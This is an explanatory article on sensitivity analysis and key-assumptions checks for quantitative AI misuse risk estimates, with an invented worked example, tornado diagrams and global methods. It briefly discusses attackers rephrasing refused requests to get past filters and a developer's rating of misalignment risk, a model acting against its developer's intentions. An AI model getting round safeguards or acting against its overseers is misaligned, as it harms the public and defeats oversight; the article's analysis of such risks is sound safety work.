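# Sensitivity analysis and key-assumptions checks for quantitative AI risk estimates

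## What a quantitative AI risk estimate is made of

A quantitative AI risk estimate is a calculation of how often an AI system might help to cause a particular harm, or how much damage that harm would do in a year. The calculation combines several inputs, and for the gravest harms most of them are judgements because nobody has been able to measure them. Sensitivity analysis is a set of methods for finding out how much the result changes when the inputs change. A key-assumptions check covers the beliefs that the calculation depends on but that don't appear in it as numbers. A reviewer lists these beliefs and asks which ones would change the conclusion if they were false. Engineers, intelligence analysts and health economists used such methods long before anyone applied them to AI.

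The best-known precedent comes from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its figures, and in 1979 the commission itself rejected part of the findings. But WASH-1400 had traced most of the accident risk to seemingly minor faults, while regulators had concentrated on spectacular ones, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with minor faults. Although the figures were unreliable, they were explicit enough for people to dispute them individually.

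### From a scenario to a number

An estimate starts with an account of how harm could occur. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns the scenario a likelihood and a severity. The paper argues that both are necessary, because estimating likelihoods without scenarios leaves gaps in the analysis, and scenarios alone do not help anyone weigh a risk against a benefit.

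Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and their organisation, SaferAI, has tried it out on cyberattacks. They treat risk as the product of three terms: how often someone starts a sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm that follows. The modeller picks a scenario by fixing an attacker, a target and a method of attack, breaks it into steps, and estimates every quantity for a world in which the attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then look at evidence of what an AI model can do, such as its benchmark scores, and judge how much that would change each quantity, giving a best guess and a range around it. A computer repeatedly draws values from the ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of possible results.

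A risk chain is a model that calculates a risk by multiplying the inputs for successive steps towards a harm. Its base case is the set of input values used to calculate its headline figure.

The headline figure means little until someone compares it with a tolerance line, the level of risk above which a developer or regulator treats an activity as unacceptable. Murray and colleagues cite aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers' safety frameworks instead base their lines on what a model can do. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk. Two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one has strong safeguards and the other has none.

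### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They make the arithmetic visible and do not describe any real model.

A developer wants to know how much a new model adds to the yearly frequency of a mass-casualty event, meaning a deliberate attack that kills a great many people. It uses this risk chain:

added events per year = N × p × (U − 1) × (1 − e)

N is the number of serious attempts a year, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI. Together they give the misuse base rate, which is how often people would succeed in causing the harm without the model. U is uplift, the factor by which access to the model without safeguards multiplies an attempt's chance of success. An uplift of 1 means the model doesn't help. The formula uses U − 1 to exclude attacks that would have succeeded anyway. Safeguard efficacy, e, is the share of the added risk removed by measures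 such as refusals, filters and account bans. The remainder, 1 − e, is leakage.

| Input | Meaning | Base case | Range, from lower to higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | serious attempts a year | 2 | 0.67 to 6 |
| p | success per attempt without AI | 0.001 | 0.0002 to 0.005 |
| U | uplift | 3 | 1.5 to 9 |
| e | safeguard efficacy | 98% | 99.8% to 80% |

Two attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, give 0.002 successful attacks a year without the model, or one in 500 years. An uplift of 3 would raise this to 0.006, so the model with its safeguards switched off would add 0.004 a year. The safeguards let 2% of that through, so the base case is 0.00008 additional attacks a year, or one in 12,500 years. The developer's tolerance line is 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years. The estimate is below the line by a factor of 12.5, so the developer would release the model.

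Each range covers the values that a fair reader of the (imaginary) evidence could still believe. It runs from the base case divided by a factor to the base case multiplied by the same factor. The factor is about 3 for N, 5 for p, 4 for U − 1 and 10 for leakage.

The example is simpler than the SaferAI recipe in two ways. First, the scenario fixes the harm in advance, so harm is not an input and the result is a frequency of events rather than a number of deaths. Second, N combines the number of people who try and how often each of them tries, which Murray and colleagues estimate separately.

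### Doubt about the inputs and doubt about the formula

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input in a formula that everyone accepts, such as whether p is 0.001 or 0.005. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps, pathways and equations the risk model should contain. The example assumes that the AI model changes an attempt's chance of success but not the number of attempts. If easy access to a capable assistant doubled attempts from two a year to four, the AI model without safeguards would add 4 × 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.010 events a year, 2.5 times what the formula gives. Widening the range for U would be a poor fix because the error is in the equation.

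Touzet and colleagues attribute uncertainty about AI risk to the shortage of historical data and to developers knowing things about their systems that outsiders cannot see. They add that even developers have no blueprint of a trained system. Murray and colleagues find their models hard to check against events because data on realised harm from AI is scarce. They make a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the attack rate.

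Asking an expert directly for the yearly damage may sometimes give a more accurate estimate than building a risk chain. The expert can allow for things that a chain with fixed inputs leaves out, such as more attackers adopting a method once it becomes profitable, or defenders spending more as losses mount. This is a serious reason to doubt that a chain is worth building, but a direct estimate gives a reviewer very little to check. Two experts can agree on a total for incompatible reasons, or disagree because they had different attacks in mind, and a reviewer could not tell from the totals alone. The steps of a chain are written out, so mistakes are easier to find and correct.

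### How an input becomes optimistic

An optimistic input is a value that makes the estimated risk lower than the evidence supports. A developer has an interest in a low figure, but it can also choose optimistic inputs in good faith.

Suppose two flawed studies have measured uplift, and one found 2 while the other found 5. The developer's team prefers the first because its participants looked more like real attackers, which is a defensible reason. With every other input at the base case, the first study gives an added frequency of 0.00004 a year and the second gives 0.00016, so the team's choice divides the estimated risk by four. If the team makes a similar choice for each of the other inputs, the factors multiply.

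Ranges can mislead in the same way. If the team reports safeguard efficacy as 97% to 99%, the result stays between 0.00004 and 0.00012 a year and never comes near the tolerance line. The team may have legitimately calculated that range from the scatter among repeated runs of a single test, but the range leaves out the larger doubt about whether the test resembles a real attack.

Safeguard efficacy is especially prone to this problem because it means the share of risk a safeguard removes, while a laboratory test usually measures something else, such as the share of harmful requests a filter blocks. A filter that blocks 98% of requests does not necessarily have e = 98%, because an attacker who is refused can rephrase and try again. If the filter's failures were independent across tries, ten tries would get at least one request through about 18% of the time. The 98% figure could also understate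 efficacy, since a single answer may be of little use to someone who needs fifty. Touzet and colleagues make the more general point that observing a model's outputs in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour in other settings.

A missing pathway is harder to spot because no input represents it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a real case in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' traffic for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and that its disclosure led to a retroactive change in the rating for that threat. In the worked example, suppose that 5% of attempts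 pass through a route without safeguards. Leakage is then 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%, and the added frequency rises from 0.00008 to about 0.00028 a year, even though the filter performs as well as it did in testing.

A reviewer can also overestimate the risk. Someone who combines the highest uplift in the literature, the worst safeguard failure on record and the largest count of attempts will get an alarming figure that may be no better supported than the developer's reassuring one. Reviewers have incentives too, since an auditor who finds nothing wrong may seem not to have tried. An overestimate can keep a useful model from people who would benefit, or send safety staff to work on the wrong step. An input is sound if the evidence supports it, whether it raises or lowers the estimate.

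### Who makes and checks these estimates at the end of 2026

Some developers publish assessments of their own models as risk reports. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another on 14 August. For each threat, the February report covers a threat model, the models' capabilities and behaviour, and the mitigations, which are much the same materials as a risk chain needs, but it gives the overall assessment in words. In an April update on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic rated the risk "Very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating for misalignment, the threat that a model acts against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting, from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's claim-by-claim review of the August document, the misalignment section breaks risk into the probability that a problem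 occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of harm that mitigations fail to stop, but expresses these factors in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". On the automation of research, the company writes that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It does give figures for capabilities. An unreleased model diagnosed 62.8% of a set of past research problems from inside the company, against the 85% that Anthropic associates with a model able to replace its research staff. Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at capability scores, which are only inputs to a risk model.

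Outside checking is patchy. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of the February report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but, according to thezvi, had not done so. More external auditing is planned. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general), which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments. The six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no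 deadline for finishing their work. The terms described in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, do not require the companies to publish a numerical estimate of risk.

Verbal ratings limit what an auditor can do. thezvi would lean towards "medium" where Anthropic says "low", and he doubts that the words have strict definitions. With numbers, he and Anthropic could find out whether they disagree about the chance of a problem, the harm it would do or the strength of the mitigations. To apply sensitivity analysis to a verbal rating, a reviewer first has to build a risk chain from the report's text and propose values for its inputs, which the developer can then dispute.

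## One-at-a-time analysis, tornado diagrams, and why they understate fragility when inputs multiply

One-at-a-time analysis, the simplest test of a risk chain, changes one input while holding the others at their base-case values and measures how far the result moves. Analysts usually draw the results as a tornado diagram, a bar chart with bars ordered from widest at the top to narrowest at the bottom. The method needs only a spreadsheet and works well for a model that adds its inputs. But a risk chain multiplies them, and its tornado diagram can look reassuring even when errors in two inputs, each within its range, would together push the estimate above the tolerance line.

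### Drawing the diagram

1. Choose a low and a high value for each input. YHEC's *Tornado diagram* (2016), a glossary entry from a health-economics consultancy, asks for values that are "plausible but extreme".
2. Set every input to its base-case value and record the result.
3. Move one input to its low value and record the result, then do the same at its high value. Return the input to its base case before touching the next one.
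4. Subtract the lower result from the higher one for each input. This difference is the swing.
5. Draw a bar for each input from its lower result to its higher one, in order of swing, and mark the base case with a vertical line. If a decision hangs on the result, add a line for the tolerance level.

For the worked example, whose base case is 0.00008 additional attacks a year, the procedure gives these bars:

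| Input changed | Result at low-risk end | Result at high-risk end | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| e, safeguard efficacy (99.8% to 80%) | 0.000008 | 0.0008 | 0.000792 |
| p, success without AI (0.0002 to 0.005) | 0.000016 | 0.0004 | 0.000384 |
| U, uplift (1.5 to 9) | 0.00002 | 0.00032 | 0.0003 |
| N, attempts a year (0.67 to 6) | 0.000027 | 0.00024 | 0.000213 |

The longest bar stops at 0.0008, below the tolerance line of 0.001, so the developer can truthfully report that no single input, moved across its whole range, changes the decision to release the model. This doesn't show that the estimate is robust, because the inputs multiply and several moving together could push it over the line.

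Published studies take that step. *Cost-consequence analysis of computer vision-based skin prick tests* (2024) compared an automated allergy test with the manual one in Switzerland, and took the result to be robust because every bar stayed on the side where the automated test saves money. *Cost-effectiveness of capivasertib plus abiraterone for PTEN-deficient metastatic hormone-sensitive prostate cancer* (2026) is more careful, stating that no single parameter, varied across its full range, made the drug good value. The drug missed the threshold by about $800,000 or more per patient at every point tested, so the conclusion may well survive several changes at once, but the tornado diagram didn't test that.

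### What the width of a bar measures

Elasticity is the percentage change in a result divided by the percentage change in the input that caused it. In the worked example, raising N by 10%, from 2 to 2.2 attempts a year, also raises the result by 10%, from 0.00008 to 0.000088, so the elasticity is 1. The same holds for any quantity that multiplies everything else. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001), guidance for people who assess contaminated sites, concludes that elasticities cannot rank the inputs of a product because they are all equal.

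The formula multiplies by U − 1 and by 1 − e, so each of those quantities has an elasticity of 1. Uplift itself (U) has an elasticity of U / (U − 1), which is 1.5 at the base case, and safeguard efficacy (e) has an elasticity of −e / (1 − e), which is −49. Raising efficacy by 1% of its value, from 98% to 98.98%, nearly halves the leakage, 1 − e. The same safeguards would therefore have an elasticity of 1 if a developer reported leakage and −49 if it reported efficacy. To compare inputs fairly, a reviewer should first write them in the form in which they multiply.

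Because the elasticities in a pure product are all equal, the bars of its tornado diagram differ in width only when the inputs' ranges differ relative to their base-case values. If the result is K × X, where X is the input under test and K is the product of all the others, moving X from its low to its high value changes the result by K × (high − low). Dividing by the base-case result cancels K and leaves (high − low) divided by the base-case value of X. Leakage, for example, runs from 0.2% to 20%, a span 9.9 times its base-case value of 2%, so the swing for safeguards in the table is 9.9 times the base-case result.

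EPA's worked example of adults exposed to a chemical in tap water and soil shows that elasticity alone can mislead. The number of days of exposure per year had the highest elasticity, exactly 1. But in a simulation that varied all the inputs together, it accounted for less than 5% of the variance in the results, because it differs little from person to person. EPA therefore suggests a "sensitivity score", the elasticity multiplied by a measure of the input's spread relative to its mean. By that score, the amount of water people drink and the fraction of the chemical they absorb both matter more than the number of days. A tornado bar already takes an input's spread into account, so it is more useful than an elasticity as long as the ranges are sound.

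### Two inputs at once

Suppose that p and e are both at their high-risk ends, 0.005 and 80%. In the tornado diagram, the change in p adds 0.00032 to the base case and the change in e adds 0.00072. Adding both changes to the base case gives 0.00112, but the formula gives 0.004.

The gap comes from a term that one-at-a-time analysis never measures. If two inputs a and b rise by Δa and Δb, their product becomes

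(a + Δa)(b + Δb) = ab + bΔa + aΔb + ΔaΔb

Changing a alone changes the product by bΔa, and changing b alone changes it by aΔb. The final term, ΔaΔb, is the interaction, which appears only when both inputs change. Here it equals 0.00288, almost three times the tolerance line. A sum has no such term, because a + b becomes a + b + Δa + Δb. The separate effects therefore add up exactly to the joint effect, so one-at-a-time analysis is sound for additive models but fails for products.

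Five of the six possible pairs of high values cross the line:

- p and e give 0.004.
- U and e give 0.0032.
- N and e give 0.0024.
- p and U give 0.0016.
- N and p give 0.0012.

N and U fall just short of the tolerance line, at 0.00096. With all four inputs at their high-risk ends, the result is 0.048 additional attacks a year, or one in 21 years. That is 600 times the base case and 48 times the tolerance line.

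An additive model with identical bars would reach 0.00152 at its worst, which is also above the line even though no single bar crosses it. So in any model, the absence of a crossing bar doesn't prove robustness. But a reader can find the additive model's worst case by adding up the bars, while the same sum for the worked example gives an answer about 32 times too low.

If the estimate is a pure product, the reader can easily fix this by multiplying the ratios instead of adding the increases. The high-risk ends multiply the base case by 3, 5, 4 and 10, and the line is 12.5 times the base case, so any set of ratios whose product exceeds 12.5 crosses it. A tornado diagram drawn on a logarithmic scale makes this visible, because distances add when the quantities multiply.

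The repair is no longer exact when the formula contains a sum as well as a product. If 5% of attempts bypass the safeguards, as in the earlier example, lowering the filters' efficacy to 80% raises leakage from 6.9% to 24%, a ratio of about 3.5 instead of 10. The filters' effect now depends on the bypass rate, so a chart drawn for one rate is wrong for another.

### The unexplored corners

The same failure can be described geometrically. If each input is one dimension of a space, with its range scaled to a length of 1 and the base case in the middle, then two inputs make a square, three make a cube, and every combination of values is a point in that shape. One-at-a-time analysis moves from the centre straight out to the middle of each face and back, so its points all lie on a cross. It never reaches the corners, where every input is at an extreme.

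Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) turned this into a measure of neglect. Every point on the cross lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, so the sphere's share of the volume is an upper limit on the share that the analysis explores. The share collapses as inputs are added:

| Inputs | One-at-a-time runs, with base case | Corners | Share of the space inside the sphere |
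|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 79% |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 52% |
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 31% |
| 6 | 13 | 64 | 8% |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 | 0.25% |

Even these figures overstate the method's coverage. The cross fills only a tiny part of the sphere around it, as Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model*, a paper on lithium-ion batteries.

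Leaving a large volume unexplored matters when inputs interact. In an additive model, the results on the cross are enough to calculate the result at every corner. In the worked example, the corners add information that is missing from the tornado diagram. Four of the 16 corners lie above the tolerance line, and the safeguards are at their weakest in all four. If efficacy is at its best value of 99.8%, the result is only 0.00048 even with the other three inputs at their worst.

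### Whether the worst corner is too unlikely to matter

A developer shown the figure of 0.048 may reply that nobody should base decisions on every input being as bad as it could be. The arithmetic supports the developer here, because if each input's true value has a 5% chance of exceeding its high-risk end, and the inputs are independent, the chance that all four do so is one in 160,000. A reviewer who presented 0.048 as the estimate would be making as serious an error as the developer.

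However, the result crosses the tolerance line long before that corner, when each factor in the product is about 1.9 times its base-case value. That means 3.8 attempts a year instead of 2, a success rate of 0.0019 instead of 0.001, an uplift of 4.8 instead of 3, and safeguard efficacy of 96.2% instead of 98%. All four values are well inside their ranges, and a fair reader might not think any of them pessimistic.

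Many other combinations also cross the tolerance line, with one input far out and the rest near the middle, and their probabilities add up. Suppose each range covers the middle 90% of a distribution that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and centred on the base case. If the inputs are independent, the chance that the true frequency exceeds the line is about one in ten. For less tidy distributions, analysts get such figures by Monte Carlo sampling, the repeated random draws that SaferAI uses. A developer might accept a one-in-ten chance of being over the line, but the tornado diagram does not show that the chance exists.

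The one-in-ten figure assumes that the inputs are independent, which they may not be. EPA warns that varying one input while holding a correlated one fixed can produce misleading results, and gives the example of varying people's skin area from minimum to maximum while keeping their body weight fixed. In a misuse estimate, a skilled attacker may be more likely both to succeed without AI and to get past the safeguards. Bad values would then occur together more often than the one-in-ten figure implies.

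### How often modellers rely on the method

In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) surveyed journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that dealt with sensitivity analysis, modelling and uncertainty. They took the twenty most-cited papers in each of 19 fields, reasoning that other researchers copy highly cited work. They reviewed 324 papers and discarded 44, mostly because these contained no real analysis or varied only one input. Of the remaining 280, 34% used one-at-a-time methods, 41% used global methods, which vary the inputs together, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis.

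The abstract gives a different figure, 42%, for papers that failed to explore the input space properly. A table in Saltelli and colleagues' 2017 preprint also gives 42%, against 58% for global methods, but has no category for unclear cases. The share of papers that were wrong depends on how the unclear ones are treated. In the preprint's data, 57 papers (20% of the total) varied one input at a time in a plainly nonlinear model. Another 125 did not make clear either their method or whether their model was linear, and counting those as flawed raises the share to 65%. The reviewers could confirm that the model was linear, and the one-at-a-time method therefore adequate, in only about 7% of papers.

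A later review, *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026), covers only models that value a manager's freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Kozlova and Yeomans searched the literature in June 2025 for papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, and could obtain and use 131 of the 193 they found. One-at-a-time analysis appeared in 66% of the 131. Another 22% changed two inputs at a time, which catches interactions between pairs but takes 45 analyses to cover a model with ten inputs. Only four papers (3%) used a global method. Kozlova and Yeomans observe that one-at-a-time analysis misses the joint effect even in a formula as simple as quantity times price.

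These numbers give little evidence of improvement. Of the 18 economics and finance papers in the earlier review, eight used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and five used global methods, a much higher share of global methods than the later review's four in 131. The comparison is loose, because Saltelli and colleagues chose highly cited papers from a six-year window, while Kozlova and Yeomans included papers of any date and standing from a narrower field. The four global studies all date from 2020 or later, which suggests that researchers have begun to adopt the better methods. In battery research, Zonta and colleagues still describe one-at-a-time analysis as arguably the most common practice.

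Saltelli and colleagues offer several explanations for why modellers still use one-at-a-time analysis. When only one input moves, any change in the result is clearly due to that input. Moving many inputs together is more likely to crash the model, although they see this as an advantage because it exposes programming errors. They also suggest that some modellers avoid global methods because an honest uncertainty range may be embarrassingly wide, and that the same discomfort leads modellers to "massage" their input ranges until the output looks acceptable.

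### How the choice of ranges shapes the chart

The bars of a product depend only on the ranges, so an analyst can get a favourable chart by varying every input by the same small percentage. If the developer in the worked example moved N, p, U − 1 and leakage by 25% in each direction, all four bars would run from 0.00006 to 0.0001, and none would come near the line. Even with all four inputs at their high ends, the result would be only 0.0002. Testing the corners therefore doesn't protect against ranges that are too narrow, and neither does any other method that takes the ranges as given.

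Varying inputs by a fixed percentage is common and not always done to mislead. *The economic burden of brucellosis in Western Iran* (2025) varied each of three cost categories by 20% in either direction. The total was a sum, so the method was sound, but equal percentages always give the largest cost the widest bar. The chart therefore could not show which cost the researchers knew least about.

Unequal ranges can do more harm because they change the order of the bars. Suppose the developer keeps the wide ranges for N, p and U but gives safeguard efficacy a narrow range of 97% to 99%, based on repeated runs of one test. The bar for safeguards then drops from the top of the chart to the bottom. A reviewer who used the chart to set priorities would examine attackers' numbers and skills, which the developer can do little about, and not the safeguards.

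This can happen without any intent to mislead. *Cost-effectiveness of biomarker-directed toripalimab plus chemotherapy for previously untreated extensive-stage small-cell lung-cancer* (2025) used an input's 95% confidence interval as its range where one existed, and 25% either side of the base case where none did. Under that rule, the default range for an unmeasured input may well be narrower than the interval for a badly measured one. In an AI misuse estimate, the unmeasured inputs are often the most uncertain, so the default would hide the most important uncertainties.

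The remedy is to use the same percentiles for the ends of every range. O'Reilly's *How to Develop a Tornado Graph*, an extract from a decision-analysis textbook, sets each uncertain input to its median and then moves it to its 10th and 90th percentiles, so that the true value has a 10% chance of falling below the range and a 10% chance of falling above it. This is not hard in practice, since Oracle's tornado tool uses percentiles by default and offers fixed percentage changes as the alternative.

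When an input rests on judgement, so do its percentiles, and a team can understate its 90th percentile as easily as it can pick a small percentage. A reviewer should therefore also ask for a source for each end of each range. For safeguard efficacy, the source for the 80% end might be an exercise in which outside testers attacked the filters, and the source for the 99.8% end might be the best run of the developer's own test. Where an end rests on opinion, the report should identify who gave it and what that person had seen. Saltelli and colleagues also ask modellers to be frank about how they arrived at their ranges. They add that in disputes over regulation, regulated companies usually exaggerate uncertainty to delay new rules, while regulators play it down. A developer that may release a model only if its estimate stays below a set threshold has an incentive to understate uncertainty instead,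 so a reviewer should be most suspicious of its narrowest ranges.

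## Global sensitivity analysis: varying all inputs together

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and estimates how much of the spread in the results comes from each one. It covers combinations of extreme values that a tornado diagram misses, but the reviewer has to supply a probability distribution for every input instead of two end points.

Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, illustrate the difference with the model Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, where each input ranges from 0 to 1. When they set every input to 0.1 and raised each in turn by 10%, X₄ changed the result almost five times as much as X₁ did. Over the full range, X₁ accounted for 40% of the variance in Y and X₄ for 38%. X₁² is nearly flat close to zero and steep close to one, so testing only at 0.1 understated X₁'s influence.

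### Monte Carlo propagation

Most global methods start from a Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each input.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Put the values through the formula and record the result.
4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. Read off the mean, the percentiles and the share of results above the tolerance line.

The earlier estimate of a one-in-ten chance of crossing the tolerance line in the worked example uses lognormal distributions, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the base case is the median. If each end of a range differs from the base case by a factor of F, the standard deviation on the log scale is s = ln(F) / 1.645, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. The values of s² are 0.446 for N, 0.957 for p, 0.710 for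 U − 1 and 1.960 for leakage.

This model is simple enough to solve exactly. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the result is also lognormal, with s² = 4.073. Its median is the base case of 0.00008 additional attacks a year, and 90% of the distribution lies between 0.000003 and 0.0022. The chance of exceeding the line is, more exactly, 10.5%.

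The mean is 0.00061, or 7.7 times the base case, because a few very high values pull it up. Someone who wants to know how many attacks to expect needs the mean, which is only a factor of 1.6 below the line, compared with 12.5 for the base case. A developer who multiplies median estimates and presents the product as the expected frequency makes the risk look much smaller, even if none of the inputs is optimistic.

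Simulated figures have sampling error. With 10,000 draws, the estimated chance of exceeding the line would usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the true value, but the mean could easily be off by 15%, since it depends on rare high draws. Qian and Mahdi recommend sampling methods that spread the draws evenly, such as Latin hypercube sampling, because random draws can cluster and leave gaps.

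### Measures of importance

Morris screening repeats one-at-a-time changes from many random starting points. After rescaling each input to run from 0 to 1, the analyst calculates its "elementary effect":

EE_i = [f(x₁, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_k) − f(x₁, …, x_k)] / Δ

The average size of an input's effects, ignoring their signs, shows how much the input matters. The standard deviation of those effects shows how much they depend on the starting point. In the worked example, raising leakage from 2% to 20% adds 0.00072 attacks a year when the other inputs are at their base-case values and 0.0432 when they are at their high-risk ends, 60 times as much. The standard deviation for leakage would therefore be large. A large standard deviation can come from an interaction between inputs or from a curved response to one input, and Morris screening cannot distinguish the two.

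Sobol indices divide up the variance of the result. The first-order index of an input is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X_i. The total index is

T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

The total index of X_i is the share of the output variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except X_i. The difference between the total and first-order indices is the share that X_i produces through interactions with other inputs. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) recommends using first-order indices to decide which inputs to study first, and total indices to decide which ones a modeller can safely fix at a single value. An input with a small first-order index may still have a large total index, so fixing it based on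 the first-order index alone could be a serious mistake.

Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions instead of variances:

δ_i = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | X_i)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the probability density of the result, and f(y | X_i) is its density once X_i is known. Delta is half the average area between the two curves. It is 0 if learning the input would change nothing, and it can't exceed 1. The choice of measure can change the ranking of inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, found that switching from Sobol indices to delta swapped the second and third most important inputs in a ten-input model of how metals deform.

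Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In sensitivity analysis, the analyst treats the inputs as known one at a time, in every possible order, records how much more variance each one explains, and averages over the orders. The shares are never negative and add up to 100%, because the method splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020) show that with independent inputs, each share lies between the input's first-order and total indices. They see a need for Shapley shares only when the gap between those indices is large or the inputs depend on one another. However, *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that with dependent inputs, the shares cannot separate the effect of dependence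 from that of interaction.

The costs differ greatly. The table assumes ten starting points for Morris screening and blocks of 10,000 draws for the other methods.

| Measure | Runs, 4 inputs | Runs, 10 inputs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 50 | 110 | The model is slow or has dozens of inputs, and the aim is to discard the unimportant ones |
| Sobol | 60,000 | 120,000 | Inputs are independent and the reviewer wants to measure interactions |
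| Delta | 10,000 or more, from the existing simulation | 10,000 or more, from the existing simulation | The result is very skewed, so a few extreme draws dominate its variance |
| Shapley | 160,000 | About 10 million | Interactions are strong or inputs are dependent, and readers need one share per input |

Plischke and colleagues made the Shapley figures possible by cutting the number of blocks for k inputs from k! × k to 2^k. With ten inputs, the number falls from about 36 million to 1,024. A risk chain in a spreadsheet runs so fast that computing time hardly matters, but it does matter if one step is itself a slow simulation, such as an epidemic model. The usual remedy is an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the slow model. In Francom and Nachtsheim's example, an emulator built from 1,000 runs gave the same Sobol indices as a conventional method using two million runs.

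### The variance of a product

For a product of independent inputs, a reviewer can calculate the Sobol indices by hand. Let input X_i have mean m_i and variance v_i, and let c_i = v_i / m_i² be its squared coefficient of variation. Let M be the product of the means, and let Π mean "multiply over the inputs".

The mean of X_i² is m_i²(1 + c_i), so the mean of Y² is M² Π(1 + c_j). Subtracting the squared mean of Y gives its variance:

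Var(Y) = M² [Π(1 + c_j) − 1]

If someone learned X_i, the expected result would be X_i times the means of the other inputs. The variance of that quantity is M²c_i, so

S_i = c_i / [Π(1 + c_j) − 1]

If someone learned every input except X_i, the remaining variance would be v_i times the squares of the others. Its average is M²c_i times the product of (1 + c_j) over the other inputs, so

T_i = S_i × Π(1 + c_j), multiplied over every input except X_i

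For a lognormal input, 1 + c = e^(s²). The product of these terms in the worked example is 58.8, which gives the following results:

| Input | c | First-order index | Total index | Shapley share | Delta | Share of variance on log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, 1 − e | 6.10 | 0.106 | 0.874 | 41% | 0.30 | 48% |
| p | 1.60 | 0.028 | 0.627 | 25% | 0.18 | 24% |
| U − 1 | 1.03 | 0.018 | 0.517 | 20% | 0.15 | 17% |
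| N | 0.56 | 0.010 | 0.366 | 13% | 0.11 | 11% |

The first-order indices add up to only 0.16, so interactions produce 84% of the variance. Pairs of inputs account for 39%, groups of three for 35%, and all four together for 10%. All the measures rank the inputs in the same order, but they differ widely on how much each one matters. A developer could truthfully write that uncertainty about safeguards explains 11% of the variance, even though safeguards are involved in 87% of it once interactions are counted. An index is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states which kind it is and on what scale.

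On the ordinary scale, variance measures the spread in attacks per year. It comes mostly from rare cases in which several inputs are high at once, so interactions dominate. On the log scale, variance measures how many times too high or too low the estimate might be. The product becomes a sum, so the interactions disappear and each input's share is its s² divided by 4.073. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) notes that Sobol indices stay the same only under simple rescaling, such as a change of units, so taking logarithms changes them. Delta is the same on both scales.

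The log scale is more useful to a reviewer who wants to know whether the true frequency lies above the tolerance line. Establishing that leakage was exactly 2% would lower the chance of being over the line from 10.5% to 4.1%, while establishing that N was exactly 2 would lower it only to 9.2%. The ordinary scale suits a reviewer concerned with the total number of attacks, because the rare cases with very high frequencies contribute heavily to it.

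### SaferAI's nine cyber risk models

In December 2025 SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the economic damage from a successful attempt. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step of an attack, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which is equivalent to fixing leakage at 100% in the worked example. They therefore leave out that example's largest source of uncertainty.

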